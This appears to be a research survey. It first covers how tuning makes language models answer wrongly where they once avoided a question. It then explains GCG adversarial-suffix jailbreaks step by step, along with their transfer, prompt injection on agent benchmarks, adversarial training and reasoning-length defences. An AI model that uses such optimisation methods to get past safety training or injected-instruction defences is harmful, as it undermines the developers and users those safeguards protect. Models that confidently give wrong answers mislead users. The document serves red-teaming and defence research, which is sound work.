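Tuning also changes how models respond to harmless questions they can't answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied ten GPT, ten LLaMA and twelve BLOOM models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming text or data, for example by reordering a list. The researchers collected 15 natural wordings for each task from a range of sources and sorted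 the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where avoidant covers any reply that doesn't answer the question.

The larger and tuned models gave more correct answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions, and wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance. By GPT-4, avoidance had almost disappeared. The paper measures this with i/(a + i), the share of wrong answers among all replies that aren't correct. In an invented example, an old model answers 20% of questions correctly, avoids 60% and gets 20% wrong, so its ratio is 25%. A new model answers 60% correctly, avoids 5% and gets 35% wrong, so its ratio is 87.5%. A user who believes every answer would be misled on 35% of questions with the new model, up from 20% with the old one, even though the new model is correct three times as often.

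LLaMA and BLOOM allow a cleaner comparison, because nine of their models come in matched pairs, with and without tuning. The tuned models avoided answering much less often and gave more wrong answers. BLOOM's tuned versions had instruction tuning but no safety training, so the shift doesn't require safety training. Among models without tuning, those trained with more computation also gave more wrong answers, and wrong answers made up a larger share of their wrong and avoidant responses combined, i/(a + i).

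The models were barely more likely to avoid hard questions than easy ones, and even the best models failed on some easy questions. Users therefore couldn't assume that easy questions were safe or rely on a warning when a question was hard. In a second experiment, people checking the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused some of these problems by penalising hedged or uncertain answers during tuning. Ganguli and colleagues saw roughly the opposite in rejection sampling, where models were evasive.

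However, "loss of caution" overstates the change, because when the untuned models didn't answer, they mostly produced text that nobody could read as an answer. A base model that rambles hasn't recognised the limits of its knowledge. When the tuned models avoided a question, they were more likely to explain that they didn't know, but they did so too rarely to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

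The tuned models were mostly less sensitive to wording than the untuned GPT and LLaMA models, which could get the same sum right or wrong depending on how the question was phrased. Some variation with wording remained at every level of difficulty, and a wording that helped on hard questions could do worse on easy ones.

### Objections and newer models

In *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2024), outside experts pointed out that the study's models dated from 2023. Pablo Haya Coll reported that o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, did much better on the paper's example prompts. Andreas Kaltenbrunner doubted that many people use language models for anagrams, sums or geography. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published dozens of examples in which o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other newer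 models still made the same kinds of mistakes. They call the examples anecdotal, and they chose the avoidance examples at random from the hardest 1% of tasks. The collection therefore shows that newer models still had these problems, but not how common they were.

Broader tests have since weakened the claim about size. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, for instance because they leave out a necessary fact or rest on a false premise. Among tuned Llama 3 models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on how often the model declined to answer. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that don't exist, Qwen 3 models generally declined more appropriately as they grew to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter version made up far more, as did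 the largest Llama 3 model. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) does find a drawback to scale within long replies, where larger models started with better knowledge but lost accuracy faster as the reply went on.

Training stages have a clearer effect than size. Kirichenko and colleagues followed Tulu 3 through training, starting from its Llama 3.1 base model. Training on example responses and then on preferences generally made the model better at declining to answer. But the example responses made it much worse at declining questions with missing information, possibly because they included few such questions. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, made the model worse at declining overall. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the same kind of stage also made Tulu 3 easier to jailbreak with templates. Both results are consistent with the idea that rewarding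 task completion weakens a model's tendency to hold back, but they don't establish a common cause.

Reasoning models have had more of this kind of training. In *AbstentionBench*, two models tuned for reasoning declined to answer 24% less on average than the models they came from, even on the maths and science questions where reasoning made them more accurate. Their reasoning often expressed doubt, but they still gave a definite answer. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions from six model families and found a similar weakness. They then changed the reward to penalise models for continuing to reason after establishing whether information was missing. Across several small models, this improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning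 by 44%, while preserving the models' ability to answer. The test questions were new but came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

Reasoning doesn't always have this drawback. *HalluHard* (2026) found that the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 declined to answer significantly more often than the standard version, especially on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. Tuning for goals unrelated to reasoning or refusal can also affect accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that tuning for warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. The effect of tuning on answers under social pressure also varies by model.

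Some recent models have the opposite problem from GPT-4. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which it describes as too many for them to be useful. Models with equal knowledge can also differ widely in how often they answer wrongly. On the same benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama gave wrong descriptions for 30.0% and Gemma for 58.7%. Zhou and colleagues' ratio is therefore 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma.

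The wording of an instruction still affects how reliably models follow it, although the best models are more consistent. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires a model to succeed on ten closely related versions of an instruction. For instructions about word count, GPT-5's score fell from 96.0% to 88.0% and Qwen3 32B's from 83.1% to 40.0%.

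The best current data on wrong guesses comes from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark whose hallucination rate is close to i/(a + i), or wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the benchmark has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software, and its prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the benchmark, reported at its release that Claude 4.1 Opus led the overall index because it guessed wrongly less often, while models from OpenAI and xAI ranked highly mainly because they answered more questions correctly.

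The split remains in the newest results from Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, at 79%, but two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, is next at 8%. A small model can get a low rate by declining to answer most questions, so the rate needs to be read alongside accuracy. But this result does show that a model doesn't have to be large or know much to avoid guessing.

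## Optimised token strings on larger and newer models

Wei and colleagues got GPT-4 to answer some harmful requests by telling it to begin with a cheerful agreement. GCG aims for the same kind of opening by adding a short string of tokens to the request. A program keeps changing the string until the model is likely to start its reply by agreeing. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* and used it to jailbreak several leading models. Researchers have since reported much lower success rates on larger and newer models. A low rate can mean that the model resists such strings or that the search missed one that would have worked.

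### How GCG searches for a string

The attacker first writes a target reply, usually an opening sentence that accepts the request and repeats its subject. The target repeats the subject because a string optimised only to produce "sure" could succeed by changing the topic.

The program then looks for a string that makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log P(target reply | request, string)

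P is the product of the probabilities the model gives each token of the target in turn. With natural logarithms, a target with 1% probability has a loss of 4.6, and one with 50% probability has a loss of 0.7. The request and the model's weights stay fixed, so only changes to the string can lower the loss.

Testing every possible change would take too long. With 20 tokens in the string and 50,000 in the vocabulary, there are a million ways to replace a single token, and each needs its own run through the model. GCG narrows them down in a loop:

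1. **Gradient.** The program represents each token in the string as a list with one entry per vocabulary token, set to 1 for the current token and 0 for the rest. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each list. At position i, the estimated effect of a replacement is gᵢ(new token) − gᵢ(current token), where gᵢ is the gradient there.
2. **Shortlist.** For each position, the program keeps the k tokens with the lowest estimates. Zou and colleagues set k to 256, which leaves 5,120 possible replacements in a 20-token string.
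3. **Trial batch.** The program picks 512 of these at random, makes each replacement in a separate copy of the string, and computes the true loss of every copy.
4. **Repeat.** The copy with the lowest loss becomes the new string, and the program computes a new gradient. After 500 steps, it has tested 256,000 copies.

GCG needs the trial batch because the gradient predicts the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) calls the gradient "a rather weak signal" and gives this as the reason GCG combines it with a greedy search.

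Small changes to the search method can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. AutoPrompt, an earlier method than GCG, chose one position at each step and tried replacements only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same batch size and tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat produce exact harmful sentences. AutoPrompt succeeded on 3% of them and GCG on 57%, so testing with AutoPrompt alone would have made the model seem almost immune.

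GCG can also add up the losses for several requests, or several models, to find one string that works on all of them. A string optimised on 25 requests worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna 7B and 84% of those to Llama 2 7B Chat.

### Direct attacks on models of different sizes

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports that GCG's success rate falls steeply as models get larger. The test used AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues compiled, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The success rate was 62.6% on a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion, and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion.

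The choice of judge changes these figures considerably. Phrase matching put the smallest model's rate at 93.3%. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists about 30 refusal phrases that researchers commonly used for phrase matching. GPT-OSS-20B has no phrase-matching score because it rarely used such phrases in its written reasoning.

The three models differ in family as well as size, and GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it answers, which may let it recover from an agreeable opening. To limit computation, the search used only 200 steps with 100 trials each, less than a tenth of the original number. If larger models need longer searches, a short search of fixed length would produce a decline even if a longer one could break every model. The trend also depended on the type of request. For harmful code requests, the three rates were 66.1%, 63.4% and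 12.3%, so the gap between the two smaller models almost disappeared.

Comparing models within a family gives better evidence about the effect of size. Hayase and colleagues attacked several sizes of Vicuna 1.3, using up to 500 steps with 512 trials per step, and found the larger versions harder to break. This agrees with the weak trend that Howe and colleagues found in Pythia. But the smallest Llama 2 chat model was much harder to break than even the largest Vicuna. Families also differ at equal size. When Zou and colleagues built a separate string for each request, they succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna 7B and 56% of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat.

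In one recent result that goes against the trend, a larger model was no safer than a smaller one when the attacker's computation increased with model size. *Claudini* (2026) tested improved search methods on Meta-SecAlign, a pair of Llama-based models trained to ignore instructions planted in documents. The two best methods succeeded in 84% and 92% of cases on the 8-billion-parameter version and in 100% on the 70-billion-parameter version. The attacks on the larger model used ten times the computation, enough for roughly the same number of steps. The test had only 50 cases, and the attack only had to make the model output one particular word, which is much easier than getting it to carry out a harmful task.

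### GCG against a readable search

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compared unreadable strings with ordinary language as prompt injections on the same tasks in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They used AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which a model uses tools to handle email, payments, travel bookings and workplace chat. An attack counts as a success only if a program finds that the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending a particular email. The researchers paired five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of the four settings, giving 80 combinations.

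The readable attack was TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). An attacker model, here GPT-5, writes several injections, and a judge model scores the agent's response to each. The program keeps the best injections and the attacker model writes new versions, for up to five rounds. GCG placed 15 optimised tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it, and searched for 800 steps with 256 trials per step. Its target reply was a sentence in which the agent agrees to carry out the instruction.

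Both attacks had a single-task version built for one combination and a universal version built on 18. Against Qwen3 4B, a small open model, universal TAP succeeded in 45.2% of cases and universal GCG in 24.1%. The single-task rates were almost the same, at 44.6% and 23.0%. TAP was also faster. A single-task run took about 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 for GCG, and a universal run took about 2.4 hours, compared with 21.9. These times don't show how much computation GPT-5 used on OpenAI's servers.

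TAP's advantage depended heavily on its attacker model. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-5, universal TAP's success fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below universal GCG. The single-task version fell less, to 36.6%. TAP also did no better than universal GCG on the email and calendar tasks.

The gap may also reflect a weakness in GCG's search. When Hofer and colleagues picked replacement tokens at random instead of using the gradient, the attack succeeded in about 33% of cases on two of the settings, against about 25% for standard GCG. The gradient therefore gave GCG no benefit here, although access to the weights should have been its main advantage. Token position mattered more. On the email and calendar tasks, the attack succeeded in about 14% of cases with tokens on both sides of the instruction and 3% with all 30 after it.

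TAP run directly against GPT-5 succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts, but universal TAP broke 30% of the combinations at least once in four runs. Blunt claims of authority, which often worked on Qwen3 4B, mostly failed. The injections that succeeded tended to look like ordinary parts of the document the agent was reading. So readable attacks also became much less effective on the stronger model, which the common account wouldn't predict.

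### Strings built on one model and used on another

In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that strings optimised on open models often worked on commercial ones too. They built the strings on the Vicuna and Guanaco model families and tested them on 388 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful if at least one of four strings got the model to comply. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM 2, 47.9% on Claude 1 and 46.9% on GPT-4. Without the strings, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests.

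However, the attack transferred poorly to some commercial models from the start. Claude 2 failed on only 2.1%. The researchers suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's replies and so resembled those models.

Hofer and colleagues tested whether GCG strings from Qwen3 4B transfer to newer models. They used 20 combinations on which the strings had worked at least some of the time.

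| Model attacked | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The success rate of single-task strings fell by more than half between the 4B and 32B models, but almost not at all between 32B and 235B. The 235B models have more total parameters than the 32B model but use fewer for each token, about 22 billion. Success fell much more when the model family changed, as the researchers also conclude. Some of the successes within the Qwen family may not be due to the optimised tokens, because the plain instruction alone worked on Qwen3 4B in about 25% of workplace chat cases and 20% of banking cases.

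Size can still matter within a family. Hayase and colleagues found that strings transferred from Vicuna 13B to 33B with little loss, but poorly between 7B and 13B in either direction. A longer search doesn't necessarily improve transfer. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, transfer to closed models improved during the first half of the search and then got worse, probably because the search was fitting the string to details of the source models.

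Readable attacks can also transfer poorly. Hofer and colleagues cite the public prompt injection contest, in which 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model. Poor transfer is therefore weak evidence that unreadable strings in particular have stopped working.

In contrast, *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao, 2025) found that GCG strings built on Llama 2 7B Chat did better on two OpenAI models. The strings succeeded on 9.0% of requests to Llama 2, 15.5% to GPT-3.5 and 17.0% to GPT-4, but only 7.5% to Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. If the search had overfitted to Llama 2, the strings should have worked best there. But Zou and colleagues' direct attack on Llama 2 succeeded on 56% of requests, so 9.0% suggests a weak search, although the requests and the judge were different. Another table in the paper gives GCG's success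 on GPT-3.5 as 0.5%, which contradicts the 15.5% above. The paper also didn't test the requests without the strings, so we can't tell how often GPT-4 would have complied anyway.

Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) give stronger evidence in *SALSA* that transfer can still work. They trained a small generator on 1,686 successful GCG strings from three open models to produce new strings in a fraction of a second. With repeated samples for each request, it broke GPT-3.5 Turbo on 99% of requests and GPT-4o on 45%, more than twice the best earlier method with the same number of samples. Using several source models may have helped, because the generator could learn what their strings had in common. However, both targets are old, and a request counted as broken if any sample worked.

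Transfer also depends on what the string is for. In *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades*, Yamamura and Ganguli (2024) used GCG on Llama 3.1 8B to strengthen an internal pattern of activity that predicted high marks for an essay. The resulting strings also raised marks from other models, including Google's Gemini. Yamamura and Ganguli traced much of the effect to a single word and the chat templates that developers commonly use in tuning. Because models share this weakness, strings that exploit it can transfer between them. A small change to the template greatly reduced the effect.

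### Why success rates fall

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* attributes GCG's decline on larger models to harder search landscapes. On this view, a larger model's loss has more dead ends, which are strings that no single token replacement improves even though a better string exists elsewhere. Dead ends are a problem, and Yamamura and Ganguli restarted each search ten times because of them. But the study didn't measure whether larger models have more.

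*Claudini* tests this more directly by measuring how well each method can force a model to output ten random tokens, a task in which refusal plays no part. With equal computation, plain GCG ended with an average loss of 3.55 on Llama 3 8B, 4.15 on Llama 2 7B, 5.04 on Gemma 7B and 7.62 on Qwen 2.5 7B, about a twofold difference among models of similar size. The order of the models also changed with the method. One of the best new methods reached a loss of 0.27 on Qwen but 4.49 on Llama 2. Model size therefore explains at most part of how hard it is to force a model's output.

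Safety training is better supported as a cause, since Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat are the same size but have very different failure rates. But its protection is limited. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, which was trained to resist planted instructions, still failed in every case when the search improved. Ehghaghi and colleagues even found that extra safety training made Qwen3 4B easier to break with GCG.

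Input filters can't explain the declines in open models, because researchers ran those attacks directly on the weights. Filters could explain some failures on commercial services, since most GCG strings are improbable text that a filter can easily spot. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a filter or the model stopped an attack, as was the case when Zeng and colleagues' GCG strings failed on GPT-4. At least some of GPT-5's resistance came from the model itself, because it often responded to an injection by asking the user for more details.

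Companies can also make it harder to search for these strings by revealing less about a model's outputs. Hayase and colleagues attacked a version of GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public interface, using the token probabilities then available. They got it to produce 79.6% of a set of harmful sentences word for word, at no more than 10 cents per sentence. This includes 28% that it produced in response to the starting prompt, which just repeated the sentence. OpenAI later restricted access to these probabilities, which made the attack much more expensive but did not make the model itself safer.

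The compute needed for each step limits what researchers test. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes GCG as extremely compute-intensive and uses continuous optimisation to reduce the compute required. At 1.5 hours per run, four runs on each of Hofer and colleagues' 80 combinations would take 480 hours on a 4-billion-parameter model. If the time grew in proportion to size, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 8,400 hours. Researchers therefore tend to shorten the search or build strings on small models, and both choices lower the success rate they report for large ones.

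Poor transfer is the simplest explanation for the very low rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, since nobody searched for strings directly on those models. Safety training may also lower the rates. For open models, the evidence favours training and limited search effort as the main explanations, with size contributing less.

### Telling a resistant model from a failed search

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), published a month before GCG appeared, reported that existing attacks had little success against chat models. Either the models were robust or the attacks were too weak to show otherwise. The paper proposed testing attacks on problems with known solutions. Researchers first use brute force to find prompts that make a model produce a rare piece of text, then run the attack on the same set of possible prompts. If the attack finds nothing, the attack is at fault,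 because a solution exists. GCG's success soon afterwards showed that weak attacks were at least part of the reason for the earlier failures.

Running a better search on the same weights is another good test. *Claudini* used AI agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 to write and test new search algorithms, starting from 33 published methods. The agents mostly combined existing ideas and adjusted settings. On Meta-SecAlign 70B, the best earlier method succeeded in 82% of cases even after tuning, while the best new ones succeeded in 100% with the same amount of computation. On GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or harmful, the success rate rose from 47.5% to 80%. The models hadn't changed, so in the extra cases the earlier searches had missed strings that worked.

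That makes the 4.0% rate for GPT-OSS-20B hard to interpret. The classifier is closely related to GPT-OSS-20B, but getting it to label a harmful message as safe is a different task from getting GPT-OSS-20B to answer a harmful request. The attack on the classifier also used a target reply that skipped its reasoning, while the standard GCG target only specifies an agreeable opening. A longer search with a better target might succeed against GPT-OSS-20B much more often.

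Other work suggests that searching more widely helps. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, replace one long search with many short ones and continue only the most promising. They also give more weight to requests that are hard to break, because the average loss can fall even when the string improves only on easy requests. These changes made several GCG-based methods more successful and shortened the search. A single failed string is particularly weak evidence that a model resists such attacks, because strings built with the same settings can differ widely in strength. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found this variation among 1,200 strings built on Gemma 2 2B.

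Researchers can learn more from a failed attack if they also report the final loss. A high loss means the search never made the target reply likely, so the test provides little evidence about how the model behaves after such an opening. A low loss followed by a refusal or a harmless answer is better evidence of resistance, although a different target might still work. Even an agreeable opening may not lead to harmful content. When *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* added some randomness to GCG's choices, the success rate on Llama 3.2 1B rose from 68.7% to 73.6% when measured by phrase matching, but hardly changed when GPT-4o judged the replies.

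None of these checks can prove that a model is safe from every string, and outsiders can't run most of them on closed models. The rates below 2% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 measure how well strings from one small Qwen model transfer to them. Only the companies that hold the weights can measure how often a direct search would succeed.

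## Model size, training against attacks and the balance of computing effort

With open models, researchers can search directly for adversarial strings and repeat the search at many model sizes. Howe and colleagues had found only a weak benefit from size in early tests on Pythia models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (ICML 2025), they tested this on a much larger scale. They varied the size of the model, the compute used to defend it and the compute used to attack it, to see whether attackers or defenders gain as all three grow.

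### Size without safety training

The study used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. For most of the tests, the researchers turned the models into classifiers by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels. They trained each classifier on 20,000 examples of a single task. The six tasks were spotting spam, telling whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless one, checking whether two passwords match, and picking the longer of two words. The Qwen classifiers did only the first four.

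Classifiers avoid two of the problems with measuring jailbreaks. An attack succeeds if it turns a correct label into a wrong one, so nobody has to judge the reply, and mistakes the model would have made anyway don't count. Even the smallest Pythia model did well on most of the tasks before any attack, but it wouldn't do well on a task that required it to write answers.

All three attacks add tokens to the end of the text. GCG optimises 10 tokens separately for each text. BEAST builds a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step. The third attack, a baseline, tries up to 1,280 random strings of 10 tokens.

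The effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, larger models were often safer, but attack success rose between the models with 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters. On word length, size gave no protection. Size seemed to help the Qwen models on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness. Howe and colleagues suspect that differences between the Qwen models are small partly because larger models wrote much of their training text.

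GCG ran for only ten steps on spam and film reviews and two on word length, because the researchers wanted to avoid success rates near 0% or 100%. The results therefore show how easily each model breaks, but give little evidence about whether it could withstand a determined attacker.

Extra attack computation had a much more regular effect than model size. The results roughly followed

odds of success = constant × (attack computation)^a.

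If a is 0.5, for example, an attacker who uses four times as much compute doubles the odds of success. Larger Pythia models also took more steps to break, while the Qwen models took about the same number at every size.

The seventh task was refusing harmful requests. The researchers attacked the official instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 with GCG, and each larger model was harder to break than the last. They attribute this to safety training, which the classifiers lacked. The comparison isn't quite even, because an attack counted only on requests that the model had refused beforehand, which were about 56% for the smallest model and 98% for the largest. The smallest model probably refused the most blatant requests, which should have made it look safer than it was, so the true trend may be steeper.

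### Training against attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on successful attacks against it. The developer has to keep finding new attacks, because the model learns to resist the old ones. In each round, Howe and colleagues ran an attack, usually GCG, on 200 texts against the current version of the model and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts, up to 800 from the pool and the rest unaltered. Once the pool held more than 800, they favoured recent attacks and those on which the model did worst. They also strengthened GCG from 8 steps at the start of training to 64 at the end, since a weak attack soon stopped working.

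Training against attacks cut GCG's success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, but more total computation because each round required more.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed these data with a method fixed in advance, using Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. On spam, the computation needed to reduce GCG's success rate to 10% grew as size^0.60, while the number of training examples fell as size^(−0.42). A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times the computation and 62% fewer examples. The computation for Pythia's original training grows in direct proportion to size, so the defence would add about 0.3% to it for the smallest model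 and 0.03% for the largest.

The exponents for three other tasks were lower still, between 0.35 and 0.49. But the training schedule changed with size. The smallest models went through 60 rounds against slowly strengthening attacks and the largest through 5, which probably inflated the computing effort measured for the small models and made size look more helpful than it is. Canale checked the four smallest sizes, which shared a schedule, and got an exponent of 0.25, but the 95% interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to be conclusive.

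Howe and colleagues' suggestion that efficient learning explains the steady trend in refusals is also uncertain. Their larger Pythia classifiers kept their initial lead during adversarial training but didn't extend it, and the Qwen classifiers differed less by size. Qwen's developer may also have trained its larger models to refuse more thoroughly.

### Attacks that the training left out

Developers rarely know which attacks a model will face, so it matters whether training against one attack protects against others. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. Moving the adversarial string was a harder test. When Howe and colleagues put it 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large Pythia models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the start, no model was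 reliably protected, although they ran that test only once because it took so much computation. Protection also depended on the difficulty of the task. The smallest Qwen model resisted the moved string when classifying spam but not when choosing the more harmless conversation.

Training on a weak attack gave limited protection against a strong one. In Canale's reanalysis, no model of any size got GCG's success rate down to 10% after training on random tokens. A similar mismatch may explain why extra safety training made Qwen3 4B easier to break with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that its developer used natural-language attacks, which look nothing like GCG's strings.

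In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that the mismatch also occurs in the other direction in models that score texts. One of these was a reranker, which orders search results by relevance. Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised its score 21.1% of the time. Training against token swaps chosen with gradients, a method closely related to GCG, left this rate at 21.8%. Training against added sentences cut the rate to 0.2%, but token swaps then succeeded every time, up from 97.9%. A combination of training methods kept the rate for added sentences at 0.3% and more than doubled the number of steps token swaps needed, though the swaps still usually succeeded.

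Tamber and colleagues also compared three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model. Reward models score replies so that developers can train other models to write better ones. As far as the researchers know, Skywork-Reward-V2 has had no adversarial training. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits to letters and words | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
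| Token swaps chosen with gradients | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Word swaps suggested by a language model | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Unrelated sentence added to a good reply | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The added sentence worked about four times as often on the largest model as on the smallest. It was the only attack in the table that got steadily stronger with size, but it still rarely succeeded, and nearly all of the increase came between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion model was built on Llama 3.1 and the other two on Llama 3.2, so size may not be the only cause. The middle model was the safest against the other three attacks. Gradient attacks did not weaken steadily with size, contrary to what the common account would predict.

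### Who gains when both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues combined their results into a balance curve for each size of Pythia. For the spam task, they plotted the computation an attacker must spend on one email for a 2% success rate against the computation the defender has spent on adversarial training. Both scales are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means that

attack computation needed = c × (defence computation)^s.

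With a slope of 1, the attacker would have to double its compute each time the defender did to keep the same success rate. All the measured slopes were below 1. The paper gives no single value, but with an illustrative slope of 0.8, the attacker would need only 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as much compute each time the defender doubled its own. After ten doublings, the defender would be using 1,024 times its original compute, while the attacker would need only 256 times its own. If both sides double their compute, the attacker's success rate therefore goes up. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

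The slope compares only how fast the attacker's and defender's compute grow, so a slope below 1 doesn't mean that attacking takes less compute than defending, or the reverse. The two sides also use their compute differently. The defender trains the model once, which protects it against every later attack of that kind, while the attacker in this study has to spend compute again on each email.

The researchers still think that defence could win in the long run, because c in the formula grows with model size, which shifts the whole curve in the defender's favour. Suppose that c grows as size^0.3, where the exponent is again invented. If the developer doubles both model size and the computation for adversarial training, the attacker needs 2^(0.8 + 0.3), or 2.14, times as much computation to keep up. Doubling the model's size is itself expensive, but developers often do it anyway to make the model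 more capable.

This argument depends on the trend continuing well beyond 11.6 billion parameters, and on the results for spam filters also applying to assistants that write open-ended replies. It also depends on the attacker continuing to use the method the model was trained against. Better search algorithms, like those in *Claudini*, would lower c without any change to the model, and attack strings found on a small model that also work on the target would save the attacker some computation. Larger models are also more attractive targets, so attackers may be willing to put more effort into attacking them.

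Defenders can improve their methods too. GCG is slow at finding training examples, and Howe and colleagues note that searching a model's internal representations is more efficient. Developers can also add filters, but a filter for improbable text would have been poorly suited to detecting BEAST, which raised a text's peak improbability in only 2 of 21 cases in a small sample.

Any estimate of the balance also depends on giving the attacker a large enough computing budget, because a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Tamber and colleagues trained a search model to resist simple edits. The training cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 9% under a modest search, but only from nearly 100% to 78% when the attack used more candidates and four times as many steps.

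### Longer reasoning as a defence

A developer can also use more computation when the model answers, by letting it reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this at OpenAI on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models. They did no adversarial training for these tasks and only increased the reasoning effort.

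Letting the model reason for longer was an effective defence on tasks with a clear right answer. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem while ignoring a marked passage, which an attacker controlled and used to try to make it give a particular wrong answer. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, sometimes after an initial rise. The researchers think this rise occurs because a model needs some reasoning to follow a complicated malicious instruction. Instructions planted in web pages also failed almost completely once the model reasoned for long enough.

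Forty human red-teamers then attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five levels of reasoning, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. More reasoning made the model harder to attack, but a patient attacker could still easily make enough attempts to succeed.

For harmful requests, longer reasoning helped against a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks but made little difference against an attacker model that could keep rewording the request. That attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the test than to the model. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose from the request, the model gave an answer that its rules arguably allowed, and the automatic judge still counted the attack as a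 success. If they are right, longer reasoning can help a model apply clear rules but can't fix vague ones.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern in 12 open models. The researchers held the reasoning to a set length by cutting it off or telling the model to continue. Raising that length from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to 75%. The prompt had told the model to ignore such instructions, so longer reasoning gave it more chance to notice and apply that rule. Qwen3 8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every length.

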